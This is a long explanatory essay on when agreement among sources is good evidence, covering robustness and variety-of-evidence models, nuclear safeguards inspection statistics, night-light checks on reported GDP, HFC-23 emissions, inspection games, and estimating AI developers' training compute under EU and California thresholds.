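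Some philosophers reply that the proofs hold too little fixed when comparing the sets. Others accept the proofs but argue that a guarantee is a demanding standard. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, almost all the established measures rated the more probable set as more coherent in most cases. Coherence may therefore be a reasonable rough guide, but a coherence score cannot replace information about the sources.

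### Why different methods help

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods. Two measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method. If they do not, the method is producing much of the apparent agreement. An outsider with data on many companies could apply the same test to electricity-based estimates of a resource. If these correlate more strongly with electricity-based estimates of something else, such as staff numbers, than with delivery-based estimates of the same resource, they probably reflect electricity use more than the resource.

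The philosopher William Wimsatt generalised the idea in 1981 and called it robustness. A result is robust if several independent methods all detect it, but Wimsatt warned that robustness can be illusory when the methods share a hidden fault.

The usual example of success is the French physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. In the early twentieth century, Perrin compared thirteen ways of determining it. They used evidence as different as the movement of tiny grains in liquid, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The results ranged from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, and they helped persuade scientists that atoms exist.

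The methods all assumed that matter consists of molecules, so they were not fully independent. But if that assumption had been false, there would have been no reason for measurements of the sky and of radium to give similar numbers. A shared assumption undermines agreement only if its failure would push the results in the same direction. Perrin's results supported a rough value much better than a precise one, since most were higher than the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³.

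Philosophers still dispute what Perrin achieved. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues that the familiar story distorts both the work and its significance. He objects to using the case as proof that unobservable things are real. A company's resource use raises no such doubt about existence, so the case's lesson about method applies here more easily than its lesson about what is real.

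It is also hard to say exactly how methods must differ. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon separate two kinds of independence that people often confuse. Lines of evidence may depend on different materials, assumptions or theories, or they may be probabilistically independent. Stegenga and Menon show that the first kind does not guarantee the second, and that evidence from different methods can sometimes confirm a claim less.

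Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that definitions in terms of probabilistic independence also miss the kind of diversity that matters. He prefers an approach inspired by Paul Horwich, in which diverse evidence is valuable because it eliminates rival explanations. If two estimates that share a conversion factor both match a report of 100, a third that also uses the factor can't rule out a mistake in it, however different its data are, but a direct count at a few sites could. Outsiders can use this approach to choose their next source by looking for one that would disagree if the most plausible rival explanation were true. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) explores the limits of Schupbach's account where the agreeing results come from models, as many outside estimates do.

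A second method also protects against a mistake in the first. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from the security of the claim that it is evidence. The precise source has a likelihood ratio of 90 only if its assumptions hold. A second source with different assumptions can make it safer to rely on that ratio, even if it would add little to a calculation that took the first source's assumptions for granted.

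### When varied evidence confirms less

Other things being equal, more varied evidence should support a claim more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or random, giving a yes at a fixed rate regardless of the truth. They compared two yes answers from one instrument with one yes from each of two independent instruments.

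Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, an unreliable one says yes 20% of the time, and the claim starts at 50%. One yes raises the claim to 69.2%. A second yes from the same instrument raises it to 87.9%, but a yes from a separate instrument raises it only to 83.5%. The reason is that an instrument that answers at random would rarely say yes twice. The repeated answer raises the chance that the single instrument is reliable to 76%, compared with 46% for each of the two separate ones. For repeated tests of the same thing, two instruments are better only if

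(1 − chance of being reliable) × (1 − rate of random yes answers) < ½

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the idea that a faulty source answers at random. He assumed instead that it has a fixed bias and gives the same answer every time. With the same numbers, the ranking reverses:

| Source of the second yes | Faulty sources answer at random | Faulty sources have a fixed bias |
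|---|---|---|
| The same source | 87.9% | 69.2% |
| A separate source | 83.5% | 83.5% |

If a source has a fixed bias, consulting it again adds nothing. A fixed bias is usually the better model for outside estimates, because an analyst who uses the wrong conversion factor will repeat the mistake in every estimate.

Claveau and Grenier showed in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that, in this model, two fully independent sources are always better than one source consulted twice. But they found another exception, concerning what the sources examine. Suppose a company's claim, if true, could leave two kinds of trace, such as a new power connection and a bulk order for cooling equipment. Each appears in 33% of cases if the claim is true and in 1% if it is false. One analyst has a 75% chance of being reliable and about an 8% chance of always saying yes.

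If the analyst reports the first trace, the probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to 79%. If the same analyst then reports the second trace, it falls to 67%. A true claim would leave both traces only about 11% of the time, so two reports suggest that the analyst always says yes. The probability of that rises from 39% after the first report to 67% after the second. If a separate, equally good analyst had reported the second trace, the probability that the claim is true would have risen to 93%.

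Claveau and Grenier found that, in 28% of the possible parameter combinations for a shared source and 18% for independent sources, testing two consequences was worse than testing one twice. Variety is therefore a rule of thumb with exceptions, though these percentages don't measure how often the exceptions arise in practice, since real cases need not be spread evenly over the combinations.

In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes allowed reliable sources to make random errors and biased sources to respond partly to the truth. The rule favoring varied evidence still failed, though less often. In their model, repeating the same test is better when a biased source distinguishes true claims from false ones better than an unbiased source does. Repeated yes answers then suggest that the source is biased, which in this case makes its answers better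 evidence. Their full article, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, also notes that in Bovens and Hartmann's model, oddly, a run of identical answers from one instrument is never grounds for suspicion, however long it gets.

### When unanimity is suspicious

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated when further agreement should reduce confidence. In one example, a police line-up, they assumed from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups have a hidden bias, for instance because the suspect stands out, which makes every witness 90% likely to choose the suspect, guilty or not.

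If the chance of guilt starts at 50%, three unanimous witnesses raise it to about 94%. A fourth who agrees lowers it to 92%, and with ten it is down to about 59%. Ten good witnesses would rarely all identify the right person, so a biased line-up becomes the better explanation. The probability never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

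Gunn and colleagues link this result to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all its judges voted to convict. They acknowledge that the exact curves are unlikely to be right because the judges talked to one another.

The same effect appears with the three detectors. Suppose a common fault has a 1% chance of making them all report yes. Three yes answers then give a probability of 92.2% instead of 99.2%, which is lower than if we knew that one detector was a copy. A yes from a fourth detector lowers the probability to 91.1%, but a no raises it to 96.6% because it rules out the fault.

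If c is the probability of a fault that makes every source agree with a claim even when it is false, the sources will all agree with a false claim at least a fraction c of the time. The likelihood ratio for unanimous agreement is therefore at most 1/c. If c is 1%, the limit is 100, however many sources there are.

Further agreement lowers confidence only when a fault would produce agreement more readily than the truth would. If the detectors never missed a true claim, more yes answers would not lower the probability, though the 1% fault would still cap it at 96.2%. Gunn and colleagues also note that confidence can recover if the faulty tests' results still depend somewhat on the truth, and that when biases vary in size, the result depends heavily on their distribution, which an outsider will seldom know. Their result is useful in practice for showing how small the chance of a common fault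 must be before agreement among many sources deserves much confidence.

### Conditions for counting agreement

Agreement is good evidence for a reported figure when all of these conditions hold:

- **Separate origins.** Outsiders have followed each source back to its own measurement and found no common document, conversion factor or definition that could push the errors the same way.
- **A real chance of disagreement.** The sources are precise enough that they would probably have missed the reported figure if a stated alternative were true.
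- **No adjustment or selection.** Analysts fixed their methods before they saw the figure, and whoever cites the sources includes those that disagree.
- **Plausible scatter.** The estimates differ by about as much as their stated errors imply.
- **No better rival explanation.** At least one source would have disagreed if the most plausible common fault had occurred.

Outsiders can rarely confirm all of this, but they can roughly estimate the chance of a fault that would make every source agree. If they cannot justify an estimate below 5%, they should not claim a likelihood ratio above 20.

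## Testing a figure that its reporter may have misstated

An outside analyst usually gets a figure wrong by accident. The organisation that reports the figure may also get it wrong on purpose, so the error model for a report needs another term:

reported figure = true value + honest error + misstatement

Unlike an instrument's error, a reporter's misstatement depends on the reporter's incentives. Suppose a company has promised investors that it will use at least 100 units of some resource this year. If it uses 110, it has no reason to lie and reports 110. If it uses 95 or 90, it may still report 100, so the size of its error depends on the true figure. The error also depends on how much the company would lose by missing the target and whether it expects anyone to check. If it used 90 and an auditor is due next month, it might report 90.

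Triple collocation assumes that errors are unrelated to the true value, which is false here. A track record is also less useful for a company than for an instrument. Checking the company's reports against the truth in three good years would show a perfect record, but would reveal almost nothing about how it reports in a bad year.

Misstatements also do not cancel out when many people make them. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2019) describes how local officials in China invented growth in harvests during the Great Leap Forward because they were afraid to report failure. If they had only been careless, some would have reported too little. Instead, the figures grew again at each level of the bureaucracy, until reported grain production for 1958 was 50% above the real amount.

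### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on this problem for decades. Operators of civil nuclear facilities declare how much uranium or plutonium they hold, and the agency's inspectors try to verify that nobody has diverted any of it to weapons.

The basic calculation is a material balance, which is opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments and closing stock. If nothing is missing and every measurement is perfect, the balance is zero. But all four numbers come from the operator, so the balance alone only tests whether they are consistent with each other. An operator who removes 8 kg of plutonium can bring the balance back to zero by overstating the closing stock by the same amount.

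Inspectors therefore remeasure some of the items themselves, picking them at random after the operator has declared the mass in every item (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017, *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*). The operator often has the better measurement because it can send samples to a laboratory for chemical analysis. Inspectors typically bring a radiation detector to the site and use it on items that may differ from the ones they calibrated it on, so much of the noise in the comparison comes from their measurements.

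Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, describe two tests that use these pairs of measurements. One looks at each item separately and raises an alarm if

(declared mass − inspector's mass) / declared mass > 3δ

Here δ is the standard deviation of the relative difference when the operator is honest. Its square is the sum of four variances, one each for the operator's random error, the operator's systematic error, the inspector's random error and the inspector's systematic error. If the errors are normally distributed, an honestly reported item sets off the alarm about once in 740 tests.

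The other test looks for a pattern across items. If a group contains N items and the inspectors measure n of them, the D statistic (D for difference) is

D = N × average of (declared mass − inspector's mass)

It estimates how much the operator has overstated the whole group. If the sizes of the errors don't depend on the size of the item, its standard deviation is

N × √(σR²/n + σS²)

where σR² combines the two parties' random error variances and σS² their systematic ones. Measuring more items shrinks only the first term. When errors grow with the mass of an item, as they usually do in this work, differences in size between items add some further variance. In one example from Burr and colleagues, allowing for this raised the standard deviation of D by 15%.

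Which test works better depends on how the operator cheats. One of their examples has 200 items of 1 kg each. The operator's measurements have a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.1%, and the inspectors' have 5% and 0.5%. The inspectors remeasure 22 items, which gives D a standard deviation of 2.4 kg. The operator has taken 8 kg of plutonium, the IAEA's "significant quantity", meaning roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The formulas give these chances of detection, with the D test set to a 5% false-alarm rate and the item tests producing a false alarm in about 3% of honest inspections:

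| How the operator took 8 kg | Item tests | D statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 40 g from each of the 200 items | 25% | 95% |
| Everything from 8 items | 61% | 63% |

A shortfall of 40 g is less than one standard deviation for a single item, so the item tests usually miss it, but such shortfalls add up in D. An empty item is obvious to anyone who measures it, but a random sample of 22 has a 39% chance of including none of the eight empty items, in which case neither test can detect them. Inspectors would have to remeasure 62 items to have a 95% chance of picking at least one.

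The D statistic loses its advantage when systematic error is large. Burr and colleagues also simulate 200 items of 15 kg, where the operator and the inspectors each make random errors of 10% and systematic errors of 5%. The operator overstates ten items by 8 kg each, and the inspectors measure 30 items. The item tests detect this about 65% of the time. The D statistic detects it about 27% of the time, even with an alarm threshold so low that it gives false alarms for 16% of honest operators, because the combined systematic error on 3,000 kg of material is about 212 kg, much more than the 80 kg overstated. The article prints 65% and 27% the other way round, but its formulas and its ranking of the tests fit the order given here.

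The item test also works poorly under these conditions. Its alarm goes off only when the inspector's reading is at least 47% below the declaration, a shortfall of about 7 kg for an item declared at 15 kg.

### Where the error variances come from

Both tests need an estimate of how large honest differences normally are. The IAEA bases this estimate on paired measurements by operator and inspector from past inspections. Differences that vary from item to item within one inspection indicate random error, while differences that shift together from one inspection to the next indicate systematic error, because instrument calibration and site conditions change between visits. The Grubbs estimator then estimates how much of the random error comes from the operator's measurements and how much from the inspector's.

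Inspectors can learn little about systematic error from a few visits, however many items they measure on each. Bonner and colleagues simulated five inspections of ten items each. With normally distributed errors, the relative standard deviation was 11% for the estimate of the operator's random error and about 50% for the estimate of its systematic error. The second estimate was less precise because the fifty measurements provided only five values of the systematic error.

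The uncertainty also affects plans for how many items to remeasure. In the example with 1 kg items, the right number was 22. When Burr and colleagues estimated that number from two past inspections of two items each, the typical error was 12.9 items. With five past inspections of 100 items, it was still 6.3.

Past data may also contain falsified figures. Bonner and colleagues warn that the Grubbs estimator does not account for falsification, and that inspectors should apply it only to data that show no sign of it. If nine honest differences average zero and have a standard deviation of 5%, adding a tenth item that the operator overstated by 30% raises the standard deviation to 10.6%. An alarm threshold of three standard deviations then rises from 15% to 32%, so another overstatement of 30% would not trigger the alarm.

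This happened in a set of 52 comparisons from six inspections of impure plutonium. Four of the values were far out of line, and later cross-checks confirmed that something was wrong with them. Limits calculated in the usual way from all 52 values were so wide that they included nearly all of these four. Limits based on medians and quartiles, which a few extreme values hardly affect, excluded all four.

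Such robust methods can handle occasional anomalies, but they can't detect that an operator has overstated every item by the same percentage since the first inspection, because that overstatement looks exactly like a calibration difference between two instruments. To tell the two apart, inspectors need a reference sample whose mass they know independently of the operator.

### The smallest misstatement a check can catch

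When a check finds no problem, that is evidence only against misstatements the check would have caught. Before looking at any data, we can work out how large a misstatement must be for the check to catch it.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the difference between the reported figure and the check when the report is honest. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold has to be 1.645σ, since a bell curve has 5% of its area above that point. A misstatement moves the whole curve upwards. For 95% of the moved curve to lie above the threshold, its centre must be another 1.645σ higher. The detectable misstatement is therefore

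(1.645 + 1.645) × σ = 3.29σ

or about 3.3 standard deviations. Burr and colleagues use the same factor when they require D to have a standard deviation of 8/3.3, or 2.4 kg, in order to detect the loss of 8 kg. If the inspectors in that example remeasured all 200 items, the detectable loss would fall from 8 kg to 4.1 kg. Even if they had time to measure the items over and over with the same instruments, it would stay above 3.4 kg because of the systematic errors.

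For a company's resource use, the outsiders' errors will be far larger. Say the true value is 100 units and each check has a random error of 20 units and a systematic error of 10, and that repeated checks use the same method and so share the systematic error. With k checks,

σ = √(20²/k + 10²)

| Checks by one method | σ | Detectable misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 74 units |
| 4 | 14.1 | 47 units |
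| 16 | 11.2 | 37 units |
| 100 | 10.2 | 34 units |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 33 units |

Four checks by the same method would reliably catch the company only if it overstated its use by nearly half, and no number of further checks by that method would lower this threshold below a third. Using different methods helps much more than repeating one. Four checks by four unrelated methods, each with its own systematic error of 10 units, would reliably detect an overstatement of 37 units, which would take sixteen checks by one method. Ten checks by ten unrelated methods would detect an overstatement of 23 units.

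A stricter alarm threshold raises the smallest misstatement that the check can reliably detect. If the outsiders accuse no one until the gap reaches three standard deviations, as in the nuclear item test, they have a 95% chance of detecting a misstatement only if it is at least 4.6σ, which is 66 units with four checks. That threshold may be a reasonable choice when a false accusation would do serious harm, but whoever chooses it should not claim that the check would have found a 50-unit overstatement.

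Smaller misstatements may also be caught. With four checks and a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is a gap of 23 units. An overstatement of 10 units sets off the alarm 17% of the time, and one of 20 units does so 41% of the time. An honest report is therefore 19 times as likely to pass as one that is 47 units too high, but only 1.6 times as likely to pass as one that is 20 units too high. When a company says its figures have survived an independent check, someone should quote these likelihood ratios.

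All of these numbers depend on the systematic error being 10 units, and outsiders rarely know that error well. If it is really 15 units, outsiders using the four-check test would accuse about 10% of the honest companies they test, and they could not detect a misstatement smaller than 49 units however many checks they ran.

### Night lights and reported growth

Governments have a motive to exaggerate economic growth, and few outsiders can remeasure an economy. But outsiders can compare reported growth with satellite images of lights at night, which go back decades, because lights tend to spread as economies grow.

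Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite data to compare autocracies with democracies. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the study combined satellite measurements of average brightness, World Bank GDP figures and Freedom House ratings of political freedom for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

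The central quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which reported GDP rises when a country's light increases by 1%. If this elasticity is 0.3 in a democracy, 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP. If an autocracy has the same real relation between light and output but multiplies its true growth by 1.35 before publishing it, it will report 4.05% growth for the same 10% increase in light, which is an elasticity of 0.405. Dividing the second elasticity by the first gives the factor of 1.35, even though nobody has observed true growth in either country.

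Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. The difference compounds, so over twenty years an economy that grew by 49% would appear to have grown by 70%.

Some countries are always brighter than others at the same income, because of climate or habit, so the regression gives each country its own baseline. Changes in the satellites affect every country in the same year, so the regression also adjusts for each year. It then tests whether the same growth in light goes with more reported growth under autocracy.

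The elasticities for democracies and autocracies could differ without anyone lying. Lights are a noisy measure of growth, and the noise pulls the elasticity towards zero, as it did earlier with electricity bills. If the noise is equally bad everywhere, it shrinks both elasticities in proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. But if the reliability of light growth were 0.60 in democracies and 0.81 in autocracies, the ratio would be 1.35 even if every government reported honestly. Autocracies might also be building roads and cities, which emit light, while democracies expand services, which mostly do not.

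### Does the gap follow the motive?

The best evidence against such innocent explanations comes from checking when the gap appears. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), an earlier draft of the published article with data for 179 countries up to 2008, reports several such tests. The draft puts the overstatement lower than the article does, at between 15% and 30% in the most autocratic regimes, but both share the general finding that the gap widens when the incentive to exaggerate is stronger or the constraints on exaggeration are weaker.

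The draft found a larger gap in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among countries initially eligible for grants and cheap loans from the World Bank's fund for low-income countries, the gap appeared only after their income passed the limit for this aid. Until then, a government had a reason not to look richer. I find this test the most persuasive because I see little reason for the relation between lights and output to change at an administrative threshold.

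Another test split GDP into its components. The gap appeared in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on the government's own information, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys and trading partners partly verify. It was also absent in countries that had signed the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing data, though governments that intend to report honestly may be more willing to sign.

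The draft also tested other explanations directly. Differences in industry mix, urbanisation, access to electricity and the competence of statistical offices did not account for the gap.

### Objections to the lights method

Chan and colleagues object to assuming that lights and GDP have the same relation everywhere. Latitude, electrification and customs about using light at night all affect that relation, and if these factors are correlated with a political feature, an analyst will find manipulation too readily. They allow the elasticity to differ by country, and describe their estimates as markedly more conservative than those of earlier work, including a 2018 version of Martinez's paper.

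Martinez's design already lets the relation differ between regimes and with many measured characteristics of a country, which addresses part of the objection. It cannot account for unmeasured characteristics. Giving each country its own elasticity would account for those that stay constant, but the comparison of elasticities would then depend on countries whose political rating changed during the period. A country that stayed fully autocratic throughout would contribute nothing to it. The incentive tests address the objection better, because an unmeasured habit of leaving lights on should not change with elections.

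Chan and colleagues raise a second difficulty. In data on 132 countries, they found that democracies overstate growth as well, and that an overstatement of about 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of people intending to vote for the government. Martinez compares autocracies with democracies, so his 35% measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate. His method would detect no exaggeration if every government exaggerated by the same factor. If democracies overstated their growth by 10%, autocracies would be overstating theirs by 1.10 × 1.35 − 1, or about 49%.

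The quality of the proxy is another problem. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) shows that the elasticity changes with the size of the areas compared, the share of cities among them, the period and the satellite. In the United States, GDP has kept growing while lights have dimmed. Satellites mostly detect newly lit land and barely detect increased activity in places that are already lit. Across 3,109 US counties, the elasticity for lit area was nine times the elasticity for brightness within it. Growth from building suburbs will therefore look different in the satellite data from growth in places already lit, such as when restaurants stay open later.

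Gibson and colleagues do not direct this criticism at Martinez. He uses national data throughout, so he avoids the worst mistake they describe, which is to estimate an elasticity for whole countries and apply it to villages. Urban growth could still differ between regimes, but the gap remained when his draft tested for urbanisation and for the spatial concentration of activity.

They also recomputed a well-known result from the 2012 study that introduced economists to night lights, which reported that lights explained 77% of the variation in GDP within countries over time. The software had wrongly counted variation explained by the yearly adjustments as explained by lights, and the corrected share is 21%. In the terms used earlier, a reliability of 0.21 is a correlation of 0.46, which leaves 89% of the original spread. Such a source is too noisy to show whether one government misstated its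 GDP in one year. Martinez can estimate an average because the noise largely averages out over up to 22 years of data for each of 184 countries.

The noise also varies. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026), a study of lights in Italy, the United States, Brazil and Indonesia, finds that predictions are least accurate in the dimmest places and that analysts must recalibrate the relation when they move between large and small areas.

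One way to test the method is to apply it to figures known to be false. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) measures how far cities' reported GDP departs from the level expected from their lights, and checks whether this measure behaves as it should in documented cases of local falsification. It also repeats the analysis using only each city's rank by GDP and by light, in case the result depends on the exact form of the relation between the two. Known cases serve the same purpose as definitive checks on a subset of patients, but falsifiers who were caught may have been less careful than those who were not.

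Together, the incentive tests make it likely that autocracies exaggerate growth more than democracies do. The figure of 35% is much less secure, since it depends on the two groups' lights being equally informative, and it is also an average. The draft used each country's political rating to adjust its growth, which cut China's total growth between 1992 and 2008 from more than 1.2 on a logarithmic scale to just under 0.9. The reported figures had the economy growing to more than 3.3 times its original size, and the adjustment reduced that to just under 2.5 times. But this adjustment reflects what governments with such ratings do on average, and China could have exaggerated by more, by less or not at all.

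Applying the design to companies would require many companies that report the same quantity, a proxy that works equally well for all of them, and a group with good reason to report honestly. The design would not work with a single reporter, because there would be no second elasticity to divide by.

### A gap too large to be error

Outsiders can sometimes test a reported figure without a comparison group, if a physical measurement is precise enough and differs enough from the figure. The greenhouse gas HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. A tonne of it warms the climate more than ten thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, but factories can capture and destroy it. China and India, which make most of the world's HCFC-22, began ambitious programmes to destroy the gas in this way in 2015.

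In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (2020), Kieran Stanley and colleagues calculated that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. They then estimated actual emissions from the gas's concentration in the atmosphere, measured at remote stations. The gas lasts more than two centuries in the atmosphere, so almost all of what factories emit in a year is still there at the end of the year. Multiplying the yearly increase in concentration by the mass of the atmosphere, with a small correction for losses, therefore gives global emissions.

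Emissions in 2018 were 15.9 ± 0.9 thousand tonnes, the highest on record. A cut of 87% would have left roughly 2 thousand. The difference is about fifteen times the stated uncertainty, far more than the 3.3 standard deviations needed for a check. A systematic error could explain it only if the atmospheric method gave results several times too high, and an instrument maker would have noticed such a large calibration error.

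Yet the measurement does not show who was wrong. Stanley and colleagues suggest that some of the reported reductions may not have happened, or that factories may have been making HCFC-22 that nobody reported. If the cause is unreported production, every report could be accurate and the total still wrong. A global average can't distinguish between the two explanations, and narrowing down where the gas is coming from requires measurements downwind of particular regions.

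Large gaps also occur in economic statistics. Chan and colleagues cite Argentina, whose statistical institute put inflation at around 10% in 2011 when independent sources put it at 25% or more. Outsiders could collect shop prices themselves, so the government could not control the check.

### When the reporter knows about the check

Unlike an instrument, a reporter who expects a figure to be tested may change how they misstate it. Game theorists therefore treat verification as a game between an inspector and a party that can choose whether, where and by how much to cheat. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty developed this approach for nuclear safeguards and other treaties in their book *Compliance Quantified* (1996).

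For example, an inspector may have time to visit only one of a company's ten sites. If the inspector always visits the largest, the company can misstate figures for the other nine without being caught. If the inspector picks a site at random, the inspector has a 10% chance of discovering a misstatement at any given site. The inspector still makes only one visit, but the company can no longer predict where.

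An inspector who chooses sites at random should go more often to those where a misstatement would gain the company more, but should never make any site completely safe for cheating. Suppose a misstatement is worth 30 to the company at site A and 10 at site B, the inspector can visit only one, and discovery wipes out the gain but carries no further penalty. If the inspector always goes to A, the company can safely gain 10 at B. If the inspector goes to A with a probability of 75% and to B with 25%, the company's expected gain is 7.5 at either site. Any other pair of probabilities would let the company expect more than 7.5 at one of the sites.

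When the selection is revealed matters as much as whether it is random. Nuclear operators declare every item before they learn which ones inspectors will measure. If they knew the selection first, they could declare those items accurately and misstate the rest, and inspectors could learn nothing about the rest from the sample.

Whether a given chance of discovery deters anyone depends on the stakes. If a company gains G when nobody notices and loses L when somebody does, cheating does not pay as long as

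L/G ≥ (1 − p)/p

where p is the probability of discovery. At 10%, the loss has to be at least nine times the gain. At 50%, it only has to equal it.

Randomness doesn't help if the reporter can influence the source. Chan and colleagues recount that Stalin had announced a Soviet population of 168 million, but the 1937 census found 162 million. He had census officials arrested, and some of them shot. A new census in 1939 found 171 million. This was little confirmation of his announcement, because the officials had reason to fear reporting a lower figure. A company has a milder form of the same influence when it pays for an outside estimate or decides who may see the data behind it.

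A reporter can also influence a proxy without influencing the people who measure it. A company that learns analysts infer its resource use from its electricity bills can leave idle equipment running. The bills were reliable and independent evidence until the company had a reason to inflate them. Faking a proxy is harder when it costs nearly as much as the real thing, as it would for a government lighting up empty countryside, and close to impossible when the proxy is a measurement of the atmosphere.

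Even a random check that nobody can influence leaves room for small misstatements. The four checks described earlier have a combined standard deviation of 14.1 units and an alarm at 23. If the company gains 1 for every unit it overstates without setting off the alarm, and loses 30 when the alarm goes off, its best choice is to overstate by about 11 units. That sets off the alarm 19% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest report. The detectable misstatement of 47 units has little bearing on this choice, because a company that understands the check will stay far below it.

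Raising the penalty reduces the overstatement slowly. With a penalty of 100 per alarm, the company still does best by overstating its figure by about 2 units, and honest reporting becomes its best choice only at about 130. Small overstatements still benefit the company because they barely raise the chance of an alarm, which an honest company faces anyway. Penalties this high would also fall on the one honest company in twenty that sets off the alarm by chance, so an alarm should lead to a closer inspection before any punishment.

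## Checking an AI developer's reported computing power

An AI developer's computing power can mean three quantities. Installed capacity is how many chips the developer can use and how fast they are. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Undeclared compute is any capacity or training run that its owner has told nobody about.

Laws on AI mostly concern training compute, while most outside estimates concern installed capacity, and a good estimate of one is little help in estimating the other. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. At the end of 2025, the chips available to OpenAI could probably have performed that many in about four hours at 40% of their top speed. Even an exact count of those chips would not show which of OpenAI's models exceeded the threshold.

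### What the law asks developers to count

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks when a model meets the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In its guidelines, the Commission also expects developers to record how they estimated the number, and allows an error of up to 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and relies on each developer to work out whether its models exceed it.

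*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses two ways to make the estimate. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 26 days, perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

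The other method estimates the computation from the model's size and the amount of training data. In the usual approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore also needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

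This developer would not have to notify anyone. But according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the 30% margin of error applies to the reported estimate, so the true number could be as high as 11.7 × 10²⁴. A developer could honestly report any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ for a model that crossed the threshold.

Both methods use the developer's own records, so comparing their results checks whether those records are consistent. But if the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has its own record of how many it supplied and for how long. An auditor could use that record to set an upper limit on the hardware-based estimate, though the record would not show how the developer divided the hours among its models.

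### Two estimates of OpenAI's capacity

The most detailed public estimates of installed capacity come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), first published in September, covers five large developers. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total theoretical speed in 8-bit operations. It estimates OpenAI's capacity in two ways, from electrical power and from spending.

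OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Before converting the 2025 figure from electrical power to computing capacity, Epoch AI allows for rounding, possible errors in OpenAI's total, and a 10% chance that the figure covers everything in the data centres, including cooling, instead of the computing equipment alone. The median after these adjustments is 1.95 GW.

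To work out which chips use that power, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, because OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts. Including its share of the other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's mixed fleet averages about 890 per megawatt. Applied to OpenAI's power, that average gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

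The spending method starts from reports that OpenAI paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. OpenAI was spending much faster in December than in January, so the method needs the rate at the end of the year. If spending grew steadily by a factor of 2.4 a year, that rate was about $24.5 billion a year at the end of 2025. Dividing it by the number of hours in a year and by the hourly price of renting one H100-equivalent gives the number of chips. Epoch AI gets a median of 1.64 million, which implies a price of about $1.70 an hour. The interval is wide, from 1.14 to 2.41 million, because the growth within the year and the price are uncertain.

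### An independent check or a consistency check?

The two results are only 6% apart, but the power figure comes from OpenAI, and the spending totals probably do too. Epoch AI describes the totals only as reported, and few people outside OpenAI and its investors would know its whole cloud bill. The comparison is therefore best treated as a check on whether two of OpenAI's own numbers are consistent with each other.

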